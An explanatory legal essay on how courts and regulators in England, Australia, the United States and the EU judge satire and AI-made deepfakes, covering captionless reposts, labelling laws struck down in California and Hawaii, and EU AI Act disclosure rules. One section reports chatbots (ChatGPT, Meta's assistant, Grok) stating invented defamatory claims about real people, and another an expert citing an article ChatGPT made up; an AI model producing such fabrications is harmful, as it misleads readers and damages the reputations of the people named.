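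Courts consider a statement's context and medium. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), a woman had written on Facebook that her former husband "tried to strangle me". The trial judge consulted a dictionary and concluded she had accused him of trying to kill her. The Supreme Court thought an ordinary Facebook user would understand only that he had gripped her by the throat. Lord Kerr wrote that people scroll through social media quickly and that their reaction to a post is "impressionistic and fleeting". The Court of Appeal later added, in *Blake v Fox*, that reading quickly does not make people careless or unsophisticated.

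Australian judges have adopted this approach. In February 2021 Shane Bazzi tweeted that Peter Dutton, then Australia's home affairs minister, was "a rape apologist". Below those words, the tweet showed a preview of a *Guardian* article about Dutton's claim that women in refugee centres on Nauru were using rape allegations as a ploy to reach Australia. The trial judge looked up "apologist" in seven dictionaries, found that the tweet accused Dutton of excusing rape, and awarded him A$35,825 for its publication to 1,221 readers.

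Rares, Rangiah and Wigney (2022), in *Bazzi v Dutton*, reversed the decision. They read the tweet as a whole and quickly, as Twitter users do, and found that it accused Dutton of being sceptical about rape claims. They treated its meaning as a question with one right answer: "A publication either conveys a meaning or it does not." The outcome depended on the preview, which Bazzi had not written. A screenshot cropped to the words "rape apologist" would have been much closer to the accusation that the trial judge found.

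### Readers who see only part of the work

*Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the leading English case on readers who miss the accompanying explanation, involved an early form of deepfake. In the 1990s the *News of the World* printed photographs showing the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people posing for pornography. The text explained that the makers of a computer game had produced the pictures without the actors' knowledge. The actors argued that many readers would look only at the headline and pictures. The House of Lords rejected the claim because a publication has one meaning and the reasonable reader reads all of it, so the court could not treat people who had stopped at the pictures as a separate audience.

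This rule defeated a libel claim by the businessman Dale Vince in 2024. The *Daily Mail* had printed his photograph beside a headline about Labour repaying £100,000 to a "sex pest" donor, but the article made clear that the donor was another man. A judge struck out the claim because the article as a whole did not defame Vince. His lawyers had also pleaded a special meaning for readers who saw only the headline and picture, but 5RB's *Vince v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, a case summary from a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the *Charleston* rule applied to that claim too.

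Vince then sued under data protection law and won in July 2026. The Court of Appeal's *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026) describes the pairing of photograph and headline as an unfair use of his personal data, since many readers look only at headlines and pictures and would have been misled. These casual readers were decisive under data protection law, although libel law had ignored them for the same newspaper page. The reasoning relied on the Editors' Code of Practice, which requires newspapers to take care not to publish misleading images or unsupported headlines, so it offers less help to someone suing a satirical account.

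*Charleston* helps makers who put a disclosure somewhere on the page, because the law assumes that the reader finds it. But the ruling applies to text and pictures published together. If someone downloads the picture and posts it alone, the explanation is not part of the new publication, and a judge reading that post as a whole would see only the picture.

### Knowledge that only some readers have

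Jokes often depend on background knowledge, and English law is strict about whose knowledge counts. A judge can assume common knowledge, such as who won the last election, and can consider linked material and other posts that readers would probably have had in view or in mind. Facts known only to some readers belong to a separate kind of claim, called an innuendo, in which the claimant must set out those facts and who knew them. Rares and colleagues repeat Lord Devlin's example of a statement that a man entered a certain house, which is harmless to most readers but not to those who know that the house is a brothel.

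Linden (2026), in *Narinder Kaur v Laurence Fox*, applied this to a series of posts and broadcasts about the broadcaster Narinder Kaur by Fox, a former actor who leads a small political party. The hypothetical reader stood for Fox's followers on X, who number about 621,500 according to Kaur. Kaur's lawyers wanted Linden to read one tweet in light of an earlier one. He replied that the court must be satisfied that all notional readers would be likely to have seen such material, stressing that this is not an empirical question about what actual readers saw. Kaur had pleaded no innuendo, so she could not rely on facts that only some of Fox's followers knew. 5RB's *Judgment in TPI in Kaur v Fox* (2026) reports that Linden dismissed 8 of her 18 libel claims.

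Synthetic satire often relies on this kind of knowledge, such as knowing the rumour behind the couch in the JD Vance spoof. The judges in Washington readily assumed that *Esquire*'s readers remembered its earlier spoofs. But the English authorities that Linden and Steyn follow warn judges against relying on their impressions of a publication's readers, so an English satirist would do better to make the joke clear in the work or the caption.

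In *Monroe v Hopkins* (2017), Warby, then a High Court judge, wrote that tweets can appear to different people in different surroundings. In his view, context for which defendants are not responsible may help them but cannot count against them. The same would presumably apply to a platform's "AI-generated" label, which the poster did not write.

### A copy is a new publication

English law treats a statement as published again each time someone reads it. Eardley (2025) held in *David Paisley v Graham Linehan* that a judge must therefore determine the statement's meaning afresh whenever a change in context might make a difference. The case concerned comments beneath an article on Linehan's Substack newsletter, where later replies had altered the thread and somebody had deleted one of the comments. Eardley gave the example of a newspaper that publishes a defamatory article online and the next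 day adds a paragraph that removes the sting of the accusation, so that only the first day's readers received a defamatory article.

Applied to *Esquire*'s spoof, this would split the post into the ninety minutes before the note and the time after it. A label added late also does not reduce the publisher's liability for what earlier readers saw. Someone who reposts a satirical video without its caption makes a new publication, and the judge asks what that post conveys to a reasonable reader of that account.

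People who repeat a statement are generally legally responsible for it as if they had made it, which English lawyers call the repetition rule. Vince relied on this rule in another case in 2026, after the politician Richard Tice quoted a post by the political blog Guido Fawkes in a tweet. Vince argued that Tice had repeated the blog's allegations to his own readers without qualification. The Court of Appeal's *Vince v Tice Press Summary* (2026) describes the rule as firmly established, but the judges would not apply it because Vince had not raised the argument before the appeal.

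Screenshots can give an old post a new meaning. In 2018 a mother complained on Facebook about a man outside her child's school and attached his photograph. In August 2020, during a political argument on Twitter, opponents of the man, James Wilson, posted screenshots of her complaint with remarks such as "Define weird". Wilson sued three of them but did not sue the mother. The judge, Spearman, had to decide the meaning of the Facebook post and of each tweet separately. Wilson also argued that one defendant was liable for reasonably foreseeable republications of the tweets.

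That argument has a long history. In *Slipper v BBC* (1990), a Scotland Yard detective sued over a television film about his failed attempt to bring the train robber Ronnie Biggs back from Brazil, and claimed further damages because newspaper reviews had repeated the insult. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out that part of the claim. The BBC's liability for the reviews depended on whether it should have foreseen the repetition. Section 576 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, contains a similar rule. The original publisher is responsible for harm from a repetition that it authorized or intended, that was reasonably to be expected, or that the repeater had a legal privilege to make.

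These rules suit a libel that someone repeats more or less intact, but a copy stripped of its caption differs from the original. A satirist can readily foresee that people will share a video. But if the original was not defamatory because its caption made the joke plain, there was no libel to repeat, and section 576 does not apply. A claimant would have to argue that the maker is responsible for the captionless version because the maker should have expected somebody to remove the caption. *Slipper* leaves room for this argument in England, but the reviewers in that case had repeated the film's own message.

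In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also often protects the person who reposts. It provides that no "provider or user" of an online service shall be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In the early case of *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody had posted hoax advertisements for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and furious strangers called him for days. The court held that he could not sue America Online even though it had been slow to act on his complaints.

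The word "user" extends the protection to individuals. California's Supreme Court applied it in 2006 to a woman who had posted another person's article to internet newsgroups. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), New Hampshire's Supreme Court applied it to people who had retweeted a picture of a school website that a hacker had altered to mock a teacher. The protection covers only information from someone else, so a reposter who adds "OMG, this isn't AI" can be liable for those words.

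English law gives platforms a narrower defence than Section 230 does. A website operator can defend itself by showing that someone else wrote the post, but may lose that defence if the claimant cannot identify the author and the operator does not handle a complaint properly. Ordinary users who repost have no equivalent of Section 230.

### One video in three settings

Suppose an account known for political spoofs posts a realistic AI video of a town's real mayor selling the public library to a developer for a suitcase of cash and counting the money to the tune of the town's anthem. Nothing in the video itself is impossible, but the caption reads "Another quiet day at the town hall (AI satire)".

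An American judge would consider the caption, the account's history and the singing together, and would probably dismiss the mayor's claim early. If the case survived, she would have to prove that the maker knew reasonable viewers would believe the video or recklessly ignored that risk. An English judge would watch the video once, read the caption as part of the same publication, and probably find that the post means something like "the mayor is too friendly with developers", which is an opinion. The mayor would also have to show serious harm to her reputation under the Defamation Act 2013. Evidence that ten neighbours had believed the video would not help her in either country.

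Next, a stranger downloads the video and uploads it to a local discussion group with no caption. The mayor now has a much better case on meaning, since only the singing would suggest to a reasonable member of the group that the video is a joke. In England the stranger has published an accusation of corruption, and pointing to the original is no defence. In the United States the stranger has probably passed on another person's information and can rely on Section 230, as can the platform. The maker can still argue that the original post was satire. An American mayor could therefore have no one to sue over a video that reasonable people take as fact. If the stranger had written "Caught on camera!", those words would be the stranger's own, and a court could treat them as a statement that the video is real.

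Finally, a local news site reports that footage shows the mayor taking cash. Readers expect a news site to state facts, and nothing now marks the video as a joke. Section 230 does not protect an article by the site's own staff. But an American mayor, as a public official, must still prove actual malice, and a reporter who carelessly took the copy to be real did not know it was false. A private person in her place would usually have to prove only negligence. In England the mayor need not prove even carelessness. The site could defend itself by showing it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but a court would ask what it had done to check the video, such as ringing the town hall. Writing that the footage "appears to show" the sale would not avoid the repetition rule.

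The law thus treats the three audiences of one file quite differently, even though no one altered it. State election-deepfake statutes take a different approach to preventing the confusion, often requiring a label in advance.

### When a chatbot makes the statement

Courts have begun to apply the reasonable-reader test to the output of AI models, which may have no author who intended a joke. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state court considered a false statement that nobody meant as fiction. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about firearms, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. Walters had nothing to do with the real complaint.

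In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open his link, and OpenAI warned users in its terms and on screen that ChatGPT's answers might be wrong. Riehl also had a copy of the complaint and a press release about it. He worked out within about an hour and a half that the account was false and never published it. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts. She also found that Walters had not proved fault on OpenAI's part and could not recover damages, so OpenAI would have won even if Riehl had believed the output.

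The ruling relied partly on general disclaimers, but Riehl also had other information in front of him, including the complaint. Disclaimers are external cues that are easily lost when text is copied. If Riehl had pasted the false paragraph into an email, the recipient would have had neither the warnings nor the complaint, and the ruling does not cover that situation. OpenAI might argue that Riehl made the new publication, and Riehl might answer that he had only passed on information from someone else. Whether a company can use Section 230 for text that its own model wrote remains disputed, and the Georgia decision did not depend on it.

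Later disputes have involved output that was more public. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he had joined the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and the parties settled in August 2025 before any court had ruled on how readers would take the claim. In September 2025 a regional court in Hamburg provisionally barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact. Grok had posted the claim publicly on X, where readers had less reason for caution than an editor who had the real document.

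### An invented reader and real audiences

Scholars have long complained that judges largely model the reasonable reader on themselves. Erickson and Bunker quote the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky, who observed that courts rarely consult polls, surveys or witnesses about a community's values and instead rely on their own intuitions, which they call common sense. In satire cases, judges tend to imagine a clever reader, probably because they would not expect readers to be much worse than they are at recognizing satire. One California court insisted that the reasonable person "is no dullard" and can tell satire from sincerity.

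Courts also imagine different readers. In the *Esquire* case the court asked what the reader would think "after a time for reflection", whereas Lord Kerr's reader does not pause to reflect. A spoof that takes a minute's thought to recognize might therefore escape liability in Washington but not in London. No single hypothetical reader can represent an online audience that includes the maker's followers, their opponents and people who have never heard of either. In *Knievel v. ESPN* (2005), American judges disagreed about which readers mattered when a caption called the stunt rider Evel Knievel a "pimp". The majority read it as a compliment, as young visitors to an extreme-sports website would, while the dissenting judge wanted to consider who had been "hit" as well as who had been targeted.

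English lawyers make a similar complaint about *Charleston*. Inforrm (2026), a blog on media law, calls the single-meaning rule artificial and arguably anachronistic, because the Lords set it before people read most of their news online. It argues that people are now more likely to stop at the headline and the picture because they have more news to choose from and shorter attention spans. On that view, Vince's victory under data protection law is a welcome departure from the rule, though the post was replying to a critic who deplored the legal uncertainty it would bring.

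The case for using an invented reader is that real readers would make the law unpredictable. A publisher can ask a lawyer how a judge is likely to read a post, but cannot know beforehand which strangers will see it or what they will believe. The American satire survey gives this argument some support, because belief varied with readers' party and a story's popularity. If courts counted believers, a lawful article might become libellous because other people had shared it. A few credulous or hostile witnesses could keep a satirist in court for years, and judges could no longer dismiss weak claims before lawyers had questioned anyone.

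This argument is weaker when the audience is small. In *Fikes v. Furst* (2003), one anthropologist sued another for telling a handful of colleagues that a university had "disowned" him. Lawyers asked the colleagues what they had understood. One called the remarks typical of what he heard among anthropologists, and another thought them extreme but within the range of academic talk. New Mexico's Supreme Court relied on their answers in ruling that they had not taken the words literally. The Georgia judge could do much the same with Riehl, the only person who had read what ChatGPT wrote. When a video has passed through a dozen accounts, nobody has a list of everyone who saw it, and asking viewers afterwards would mostly show which of them had since heard that it was a joke.

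## Can American law require political satire to carry a label?

Libel law applies only after a false work has harmed somebody. Several American states have tried to prevent confusion beforehand by banning realistic AI-made election content or requiring people who share it to label it. Federal judges in California and Hawaii have struck down laws that would have required labels on political satire. The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects people from government orders to speak as well as orders to keep quiet.

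### The Harris parody and its copies

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On 26 July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris, narrated by an AI imitation of her voice. The voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". He had about 80,000 followers on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video there the same day, and his post drew over 100 million views. This account comes from Kohls's complaint, as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

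The word "parody" was an external cue in the video's title, and it was missing from the copy Musk shared with his followers. Musk wrote only "This is amazing", with a laughing emoji. The remaining cues were internal, chiefly the absurdity of a candidate insulting herself in her own advertisement.

On 28 July, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a screenshot of a news story about Musk's post of the video, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal organization, filed for some of the law's challengers. Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an "ad" "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. He signed two on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

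The court order somewhat oversimplifies the origins of the first of these laws, AB 2839, by describing it as a response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. The companion bill, AB 2655, dates from February 2024, five months before the Harris video, though the video seems to have influenced the final stages of the legislation. Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that legislators, working with Newsom's office, replaced AB 2839's exemption for satire with a labelling requirement.

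### What the two California laws required

AB 2839 banned people from distributing certain election content. It covered audio and visual media digitally created or modified so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The content also had to meet one of several other conditions, such as showing a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said, in a way "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Fake depictions of election officials or voting machines were also covered if they were likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. The ban applied for 120 days before a Californian election and, for content other than depictions of candidates, for 60 days after it.

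The ban exempted satire and parody only if they carried a disclaimer saying that the media had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as any other text shown. Anyone who received unlabelled content could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it.

On its face, AB 2839 applied to both Kohls and Musk. Kohls's title did not satisfy the law, because the label had to appear in the video itself. The law's liability for republishing is also hard to reconcile with Section 230's protection for people who repost, but the judge did not need to resolve that conflict.

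AB 2655 applied to websites, apps and search engines with at least a million Californian users. They had to give residents a way to report deceptive election content and answer each report within 36 hours. During the 120 days before an election, they had to remove material that met the law's definition within 72 hours, along with any identical or substantially similar copies they discovered. Outside that period, and for some advertisements, they had to add a label saying the item "has been manipulated and is not authentic". Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties.

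AB 2655 exempted satire and parody even without a disclaimer, but did not define either word. A platform therefore had to decide within three days whether a reported video was satire or parody. Rumble, a video site that joined the lawsuits, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and checks content by hand. Since AB 2655 carried no penalty for removing too much, a cautious platform would remove anything doubtful.

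### The arguments for the laws

California's legislature cited harm that had already happened, in robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people not to vote. The state's expert said that political deepfakes can change how people vote or keep them from voting, and that they spread too fast for governments to correct them.

The state also argued that its laws left satirists free to mock anyone they liked. It said the definition excluded obvious jokes because they do not purport to be authentic records, and that satirists who made something more realistic had only to add a line of text. The state compared this line to the notices that tell voters who paid for a campaign advertisement, which courts review less strictly than bans on speech. The Harris video gives the state some support, since its maker had put "parody" in the title but the copy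 most people saw did not include the word.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy advocacy group, supported the state in a brief on AB 2839. It compared the law with existing rules against impersonating government officials and against using someone's image or likeness without permission. The comparison is a good one because those rules apply to the false use of someone's identity, whatever the impersonator's opinions. A convincing clone of a candidate's voice uses the candidate's authority in much the same way. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those rules, and the judge quoted the concession against the state.

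There is little evidence on how much deepfakes sway voters. An expert for the law's challengers said studies find small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text. California's expert accepted that research on viewers is limited.

### The rulings of 2024 and 2025

Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, before a full hearing. Because the law singled out speech by its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. But he found that the law, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel", was not the least restrictive option, because libel and privacy law already offered remedies and people could answer false videos with true information.

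The judge found that a label of the required size would fill the whole frame of Kohls's video. The state may sometimes compel factual notices, but a notice that "drowns out" the message goes too far. He let one part of the law stand, which required audio recordings to carry spoken disclosures at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. He also wrote that labelling requirements could be constitutional if they were narrow enough.

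Kohls's case then merged with suits by X Corp., Rumble, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to repost satire. In August 2025 Mendez ruled that Section 230 barred AB 2655, because the law would hold platforms responsible as publishers of what their users post. He reasoned that taking a post down is a publisher's decision and that adding a label is similar to editing. He ruled that the reporting system was barred too, because it existed to serve the removal and labeling duties.

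On 29 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave final judgment against California's AB 2839 in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025, 797 F. Supp. 3d 1177). The court found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content, because it banned deepfakes that made a candidate look worse but allowed ones that flattered the candidate. It wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." It also found that California had not shown that milder measures would fail, such as fact-checking, public education, or a ban limited to lies about when and where to vote.

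California proposed dropping the rule on letter size and keeping the rest of the disclaimer requirement. Mendez refused, because the remaining law would have required labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive. He also struck down the spoken disclosure requirement, which he had left in place in 2024.

He also found the law too vague, partly because a video's effect on a candidate depends on who sees it. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and appal everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal.

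The lawsuit put both sides in odd positions. The satirists had to argue that reasonable people might think their work was real, since otherwise the law did not apply to them and they had no grounds to sue. California, which had passed the law because such videos deceive voters, replied that satire does not purport to be authentic. Mendez sided with the satirists on this point because ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones, though a judge in a libel case would normally give such mistakes little weight.

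### The appeal

California appealed in September 2025, and the case (No. 25-6138) is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, and Liberty Legal Foundation (2026), which supports the challengers, notes in its brief that the ruling on AB 2839 is not at issue. The court will therefore decide whether a state can make platforms remove or label deepfakes, but probably not whether it can make satirists label their own.

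The state argues that AB 2655 does not make platforms monitor their users, because the duty begins only when someone reports a post. It also argues that the law does not treat platforms as publishers, because they have no editorial choice over content they must remove. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) calls the second argument "chutzpah", since it would let a state escape Section 230 by removing the editorial choice that Section 230 protects. The first argument seems stronger, though a platform would still have to judge every reported post and remove copies it came across.

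The challengers filed their main brief on 11 March 2026. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page on the case lists no later step, so the appeal appears to be undecided. California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service unless the Ninth Circuit overturns the ruling. If it does, the courts would need to address the satirists' First Amendment objections to AB 2655, which Mendez did not reach.

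The judgment on AB 2839 protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from state enforcement of the law. Another satirist could rely on Mendez's reasoning, but other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling.

### Minnesota and Hawaii

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deep fake within 90 days before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. The fake must be "so realistic" that a reasonable person would believe it shows the person's real speech or conduct, as quoted in Liberty Justice Center's *Kohls v. Ellison*. The offender must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deep fake. The law does not require a label or exempt parody.

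Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican member of the state legislature. As his lawyers report in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the district court held in January 2025 that Kohls had no standing to sue, because he had posted his videos with the label "parody" and the law did not cover them. Franson did have standing, because she had reposted Musk's copy, which was the same file posted without the label, and sharing it that way might be a crime.

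Franson still did not get an order blocking the law. She had waited 16 months after its passage, and on 9 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region agreed that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional. Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a judge refused X Corp. an early victory in its separate challenge because the company had not shown that the law could harm it.

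The Minnesota approach is attractive in that the maker chooses how to mark a joke and the risk falls on people who pass it on unmarked. But that risk falls most heavily on those who understood the joke. A person who shares the Harris video knowing that the voice is fake meets the law's knowledge requirement, while someone honestly and reasonably fooled by it does not, even though the person who was fooled may mislead more people.

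An expert for the state declared that free debate could not counteract deepfakes. The judge excluded his declaration because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented.

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to California's AB 2839. From February of each election year until the general election, it banned recklessly distributing digitally made political advertisements that would make "a reasonable viewer or listener" believe that someone had said or done something they had not. The advertisements were lawful if they carried a disclaimer, which in a video had to run throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Anyone who had altered an existing video or image also had to cite the original. A first offence was a petty misdemeanor, and groups representing voters likely to be deceived could sue. Satire is not among the exceptions listed in the U.S. District Court for the District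 of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for that year's elections. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she found the law discriminated by content and speaker and so restricted protected political speech. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary.

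### The federal test for sexual images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, also uses a reasonable-person test, but for a different purpose. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including computer-made images, which it calls digital forgeries. An image counts as a digital forgery if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

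The definition does not mention labels. Since it covers the depiction itself, a caption reading "AI parody" would probably make no difference. Somebody could argue that words printed across the image make it distinguishable from a real one, but the test more naturally concerns how realistic the body and face look, so a crude cartoon would fall outside it. This makes sense because a realistic sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, whereas an election deepfake does most of its harm by deceiving people. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that what is depicted is not a matter of public concern, which leaves some room for political commentary.

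### Can a label survive without spoiling the joke?

A label protects later viewers only if it stays on the work, but the labels that are hardest to remove intrude most on it. The label in the title of Kohls's video did not intrude on the work and was lost in a single repost. California's disclaimer had to be large and permanent, so it would have survived downloading, screenshots and most cropping, but it would also have covered his video.

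California and Hawaii unnecessarily worsened the conflict between warning later viewers and preserving satire by tying the size of the label to the largest text in the work. A mock campaign advertisement with big slogans needed a huge disclaimer, while a clip with no other text could have carried a much smaller one. A modest line along the bottom would survive most reposts and leave most jokes intact, though some copies would circulate with the line deliberately cropped out. The EU's AI Act requires less intrusive disclosure for evident satire.

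Mendez's remark about killing the joke is also more of a judgment about comedy than a finding of fact. He relied on earlier rulings about compelled notices, including one on health warnings that filled a fifth of a drinks advertisement. The disclaimer on *Hustler*'s Falwell parody did not stop it from giving offence. Kohls used the word "parody" in his title, but his video's huge audience is weak evidence about the effect of a label, because most viewers seem to have seen the copy without the word. An experiment showing people the same satire with and without a small label would be more informative.

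Some jokes, however, such as deadpan spoofs, work because the reader half believes them and then catches on, and a label visible from the start prevents that. A smaller label doesn't solve this, so the objection to compulsory labels would survive even a well-designed law. Under Mendez's reasoning, a state that compels a label on political speech must meet strict scrutiny whatever the label's size. His 2024 remark that narrow rules could pass is the best support a labelling law has, but neither California nor Hawaii wrote one narrow enough to test it.

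Dawn O'Brien, who sued alongside The Babylon Bee in Hawaii, planned to post two kinds of AI image of the state's governor, Josh Green. Act 191 would have required the same kind of label on both. In one image, Green holds a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". Hardly anyone could miss the joke, and a disclaimer in letters as large as the sign's would have distracted from it. In the other, President Trump endorses Green for reelection. People who know that Green is a Democrat who has often criticised Trump would see the joke, but a stranger who saw the picture without O'Brien's name on it could easily take it for news.

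## What counts as evidently satirical or fictional under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act also requires satirists to label realistic fakes, though less strictly than California tried to. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. If the deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme", the disclosure can take any appropriate form that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The publisher has to decide before posting whether the work fits that description.

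The Act calls this publisher the deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. National regulators handle most enforcement and can disagree with a deployer's judgment. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

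The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how deployers should judge whether content is evidently satirical or fictional in guidelines issued as the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). On 20 July 2026 it approved only their content, postponing formal adoption until every translation was ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By early November, its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

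### Four conditions for a deep fake

Only deep fakes must carry the label. The Act defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles something existing, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission divides this definition into four conditions, and content must meet all of them.

The content must closely resemble its subject but need not match it perfectly. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity (here, an animal or other living thing) or event. It must also be "existing", which the Commission takes to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. The content must falsely appear authentic or truthful.

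Under the broad reading of "existing", an invented ship in an invented storm can be a deep fake. The ship-and-wave video that spread from Instagram to X would probably qualify, although nobody has identified a real ship in it. The Commission's examples of content that is not a deep fake include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and a cheese advertisement in which mice argue in human language about the best cheese. It also mentions dragons, elephants driving cars, and people flying without machines.

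Content that shows something impossible falls outside the rule only if it has no potential to mislead. The very tall strangers in the fake video of President Trump in a cave do not clearly break a law of nature, so a deployer could not safely assume that a scene falls outside the rule just because it is odd.

The fourth condition covers two kinds of mistake. Content lacks authenticity if its source or the way it was made is not what it appears to be, as when a synthetic voice passes for a recording. It lacks truthfulness if what it shows is factually wrong. The Commission does not count an AI-made cartoon of an existing historical image as a deep fake. The AI image of Susan Dell in the style of *South Park* is a harder case. Nobody would take it for a photograph, but people could mistake its source and think the show made it. The guidelines treat artworks as objects that a deep fake can resemble,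 so a convincing forgery of a cartoon might conceivably qualify.

The deployer's intention does not affect whether content is a deep fake, so a joke made without intent to deceive can still be one. Photorealistic content is more likely to qualify, but photorealism is not decisive, because the Commission also wants deployers to consider the message, the setting and the people who will see the work.

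### The audience in the definition

The audience matters first in deciding whether a work is a deep fake. Invented content might not falsely appear authentic if neither its intended audience nor the audience the deployer could reasonably foresee expects it to be authentic. Cinema is the main example. Viewers do not expect the prairie behind an actor to be real, so a film company can generate it without a label. They tend to assume that the actor is real, so fully synthetic actors, replicas of dead actors and digitally de-aged actors are likely to count as deep fakes.

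A satirical publisher can use the same argument. If its readers know that its footage is invented, a fake speech may not be a deep fake for them. But the publisher has to consider everyone it could expect to see the speech, and some of them may know nothing about the publication.

The Commission requires a deployer to consider the diversity of the foreseeable audience, including children, older people and others who know little about AI, and explicitly rejects using an average viewer as the standard. Deceiving that part of the audience "may suffice" to make the content a deep fake. If a cloned voice of a prime minister announces a tax on garden gnomes, and most adults laugh but some children believe it, the children's mistake can trigger the duty to label.

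Article 50(1) governs chatbots and other systems that talk to people. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious to an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that comes from EU consumer law. A provider first works out who is likely to use the system, and then asks how well informed and observant an average member of that group would be.

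In practice the two tests are more similar than they sound, because the average member of a group that includes children is less well informed than the average member of a group of programmers. The Commission also limits the exception for obvious AI to cases that leave almost no doubt, and says that providers cannot rely on it where vulnerable people may use the system and find its nature less obvious. A code assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice, but a lifelike robotic pet does. Even so, the average member of a group may understand when a minority does not, and the deep fake test is meant to account for that minority.

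American libel law takes the opposite approach. The court in the Parma police case refused to judge a parody by the "most gullible person on Facebook", whereas a European deployer may have to consider such a person if they are foreseeable. The difference is easier to defend because a satirist who loses a libel case may owe damages, while one whose video counts as a deep fake may only need to add a small notice.

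### The limit on foreseeable audiences

Deployers must think about vulnerable viewers, but the Commission does not expect them to consider third parties spreading the content beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee from their intended distribution channels. In its examples, a deployer who shows a deep fake only in the subscriber-only part of a website or in a corporate newsletter does not by default have to prepare for the general public.

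This limit concerns the choice of channel and does not excuse everything that happens after publication. Someone who posts a video on an open social network chooses a channel where strangers, including children, will foreseeably see it. A subscriber-only publisher can foresee that somebody might leak a file, but the guidelines' examples suggest that this general possibility is not enough. A harder case is a video behind a paywall with a button that lets subscribers send it to anyone. Because the publisher provided the button, it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee outsiders seeing the video.

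The same reasoning determines whether the rule applies to people outside Europe. An American who makes political deep fakes professionally and posts them on the globally accessible internet counts as foreseeing an audience in the EU. If the videos reach the EU only through channels the maker could neither foresee nor control, the obligation does not apply.

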